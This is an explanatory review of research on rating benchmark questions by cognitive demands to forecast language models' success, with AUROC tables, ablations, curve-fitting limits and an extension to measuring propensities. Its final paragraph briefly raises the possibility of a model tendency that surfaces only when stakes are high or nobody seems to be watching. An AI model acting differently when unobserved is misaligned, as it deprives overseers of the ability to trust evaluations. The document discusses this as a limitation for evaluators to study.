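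The ratings suggest that many benchmarks measure something other than what their developers intended. A set of civil service examination questions is meant to test logical reasoning, but it also requires considerable levels of nearly every other ability on the list. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time cover too narrow a range of difficulty to distinguish a moderately good model from a very good one.

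A similar analysis of 12 benchmarks helps explain why researchers have disagreed about whether language models can reason. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which models score nearly perfectly, has low reasoning demands. Problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, on which models from that year did badly, have reasoning demands of 4 to 5. A single model with moderate reasoning ability could produce both results, so neither result shows whether language models can reason in general.

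The highest demands in GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, are for knowledge. Its reasoning demands are mostly around level 3, although developers often cite it as evidence of reasoning. The harder subset, GPQA Diamond, requires more knowledge and, if anything, slightly less reasoning.

The 2025 paper *The Illusion of Thinking* reported that models' performance collapsed on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi as the puzzles grew larger. According to the ratings, the main cause is volume. A Tower of Hanoi with seven discs takes 127 moves, and one with ten takes 1,023. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time would finish the seven-disc puzzle 88 per cent of the time and the ten-disc puzzle 36 per cent of the time, although no move requires harder reasoning than the others.

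Explanations of this kind do not always account for the size of an effect. One small DeepSeek model solved 62 per cent of the easier problems in a benchmark called OlymMATH and 13 per cent of the harder ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the harder set having more problems around the model's own level, where its curve is steepest. But reasoning demands in the harder set were less than one level higher on average, and on a standard curve a full level would reduce success only from 62 to 37 per cent. The model's curve may have been steeper, or several demands rising together may explain the rest, since atypicality and volume also increased.

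In the models' profiles, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason step by step did better at logical and quantitative reasoning, as one would expect, and also at picking out relevant information and modelling other minds. The result for modelling other minds is based on only about 300 questions.

### Forecasts for unfamiliar questions

Zhou and colleagues withheld random questions, then whole tasks, then whole benchmarks, and tested how well the assessor forecast each model's results on them. For comparison, they trained two other assessors that used the text of a question instead of its ratings. One used the average of numerical codes for the question's words, and the other was a small Llama model fine-tuned to predict success.

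In the table, the first figure is the AUROC and the figure in brackets is the calibration error, which is the average gap between forecast probabilities and actual success rates. The averages give more weight to stronger models. The baseline figures come from Zhou and colleagues' preprint.

| What the assessor had not seen | Demand ratings | Word averages | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from familiar tasks | 0.838 (0.011) | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.840 (0.043) |
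| New tasks | 0.811 (0.024) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.788 (0.075) |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 (0.038) | 0.480 (0.114) | 0.692 (0.121) |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned Llama ranked questions as well as the demand-based assessor did, though its probabilities were less accurate. On new benchmarks, the demand ratings had a clear advantage, as expected if they describe something that different benchmarks have in common. The assessor using word averages did slightly worse than random guessing there, presumably because it had learned which words went with success in particular benchmarks.

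A forecaster can get a high AUROC on a mixed test even if it can't distinguish between questions from the same benchmark. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 questions in one benchmark and 30 of 100 in another. A forecaster that assigns 0.9 to every question in the first and 0.3 to every question in the second has an AUROC of 0.81. The preprint gives average accuracy as a baseline with an AUROC of 0.5, but that applies only if the forecaster uses one average for all questions. A separate AUROC for each benchmark would be more useful to somebody deciding which of several similar requests to trust a model with.

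The demand-based assessor takes about four seconds to train on a laptop, whereas the fine-tuned Llama needed about 300 hours on a graphics processor for each tested model. But a language model has to rate each new question on every scale before the assessor can forecast the result. Rating the question may take more computation than having the tested model answer it, so the method is most useful where a wrong answer would have serious consequences or the task takes a long time.

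### How much the cognitive scales add

Atypicality, volume and unguessability are not capabilities. If they did most of the work, the assessor's success would be poor evidence for the other 16 scales. Zhou and colleagues retrained the assessor with different sets of ratings, and also with a single rating for which they simply asked GPT-4o how difficult each question was on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the AUROC for each:

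| Ratings used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| Without atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| Only those three | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| One difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

The 16 scales for cognition and knowledge do almost as well alone as with the other three. Those three also do fairly well alone, so the two groups must contain much of the same information. This isn't surprising, since questions that need advanced reasoning also tend to be long and unusual.

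The last row is a more serious problem for the claim that the individual scales matter. On new benchmarks, one crude question about difficulty gave about four-fifths of the improvement over chance that all 19 ratings gave. It also slightly outperformed the fine-tuned Llama. Much of the assessor's ability to predict results on a new benchmark may therefore come from information about how hard each question is overall.

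The separate scales also added less for some models than for others. Simple averages of the published AUROC figures for new benchmarks, with the six models trained to reason step by step separated from the other nine, are:

| Assessor | Nine other models | Six reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| One difficulty rating | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.69 | 0.68 |

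The detailed ratings were clearly better than either alternative for the nine other models, but added almost nothing for the reasoning models. This matters because the leading models of late 2026 reason before they answer. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the assessor performed poorly partly because the battery had too few very difficult questions for the best models. That may be right, but the small distilled reasoning models were also hard to predict, even though they failed plenty of questions and the smallest got only 35 per cent right.

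The ratings held up better when Zhou and colleagues changed the rater. The AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.739 with DeepSeek-V3 in place of GPT-4o, and 0.714 with a Llama model of only 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o was still the most predictable of the tested models on familiar tasks when another model did the rating, so that result isn't explained by GPT-4o being both the rater and a tested model. The filtering might explain it, because the researchers had removed questions on which GPT-4o's answers in particular were hard to grade.

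Ratings based on a question's text will also miss some of what makes a task hard for a machine. For example, GPT-4 could decode some shift ciphers but not others, and only the atypicality scale would give a rater much reason to distinguish them. Small changes in wording affected models' scores in Jo and Wilson's tests, but would usually leave the ratings unchanged. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that such sensitivity limits how predictable a model can be.

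### Curves without a bottom

The strongest model in the study, OpenAI's o1 from 2024, answered 84 per cent of the questions correctly. Newer models are much stronger, so estimates of their capabilities are less certain. A curve can show the demand level at which a model succeeds half the time only if the model fails often enough at the highest levels.

Zhou and colleagues deal with this by assuming that every model fails completely at level 20, for which no questions exist. They give this assumed point as much weight as all the real data together. The point makes little difference if a model's success rate falls steeply. But a newer model's success rate might be 95 per cent at level 2 and fall by one point per level to 92 per cent at level 5. Extending that trend would put its capability at about level 20, while a least-squares fit that includes the assumed point would put it at about level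 10. Neither estimate is reliable, because the model rarely fails at any of the levels tested.

Harder questions would solve this, and Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics to divide the current top level into levels 5 to 10. Questions for these levels will be difficult to write, because the population rule defines a level-7 question as one that fewer than one person in a million can answer.

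The profile can also underestimate some of a model's abilities when questions make several high demands at once, and harder questions alone would not fix this. A question rated 4 for logical reasoning, abstraction and knowledge of mathematics counts towards all three curves. If a model fails many such questions only because it knows too little mathematics, its estimated reasoning and abstraction will also fall. Zhou and colleagues would like more "pure" questions that make only one high demand, but found few in existing benchmarks. Such questions would help separate one ability from another in language models, as the control tasks with visible rewards do in simulated agents.

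### Capabilities at work

The workplace paper adapts the method to a different set of 18 capabilities, grouped into memory, control of attention and goals, understanding of objects and space, and social and communicative skills. This shows that the approach can be reused, but it isn't an independent replication because the paper shares several authors with ADeLe.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* explains capability profiles by comparing them to a high jumper. We can predict that an athlete who can clear two metres will fail at three, but we couldn't predict this from knowing only that the athlete cleared 85 per cent of past jumps. To make this kind of prediction about a job, evaluators would need to know the level of each capability the job requires, which corresponds to the height of the bar. The paper considers this impractical because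 employees would have to rate many individual tasks, and few workplaces have collections of tasks that a language model could rate instead, so it asked employees only how important each capability was.

The six AI systems it profiled varied more across capabilities than across model families. The employees worked in six occupational domains, but their answers converged on a shared core of capabilities. This convergence limits the ratings, because if most jobs have similar weights, the ratings will mostly repeat one overall ranking of the systems, however different the jobs are in practice. For example, suppose one job weights three capabilities at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and another weights them at 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. With a weighted average, a system at levels 4, 3 and 2 would score 3.15 for the first job and 3.05 for the second, so in both jobs it would rank above a system at level 3 on everything,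 which would score 3.

### Measuring propensities

*Recent progress on the science of evaluations* describes extending ADeLe to propensities as an especially exciting next step, though the writer, who co-authored ADeLe, warns readers of a likely bias in its favour. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) attempts this extension. The main difficulty is that, unlike a capability, a propensity can be too strong.

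One of its examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the second is best. A very cautious system will take the $10 and a reckless one will gamble on the $500. The paper therefore gives each question a band of suitable propensities with a lower and an upper limit, and multiplies two S-shaped curves:

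P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − lower)) × σ(a(upper − θ))

θ is the strength of the system's propensity, a sets how sharply success falls at the edges of the band, and A scales the result so that the highest probability is 1. In the gambling example, θ is risk aversion and the band runs from −3 to 1. With the paper's standard settings, a system at −1, the middle of the band, is certain to choose correctly. Its chance of doing so falls to about 0.54 at 1 and about 0.04 at 3. Removing the upper limit turns the formula back into the ordinary curve for a capability.

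GPT-4.1 estimates the limits of the band from the text of each question, using rubrics that run from −3 to 3. The width of the band reflects how biased a model can be and still answer correctly. For example, if a red pot holds $100 and a blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does.

The researchers tested four propensities: a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and a readiness to make claims about things one doesn't know. They kept the questions easy so that wrong answers would reflect a propensity instead of a lack of capability. They pushed models from six families towards either end of each scale and measured how far the models moved. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks that weren't used in the estimate, and combining propensities with capabilities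 gave better predictions than either alone.

The prediction therefore held for tendencies the researchers had induced. This is a sensible first test, much like recovering the known profiles of invented agents. But a model pushed towards favouring red will probably do so on most questions about colour, whereas a tendency acquired in training might appear only when the stakes are high or when nobody seems to be watching. To predict it, an evaluator would have to vary those conditions too, and the four sets of easy questions were not designed for that.
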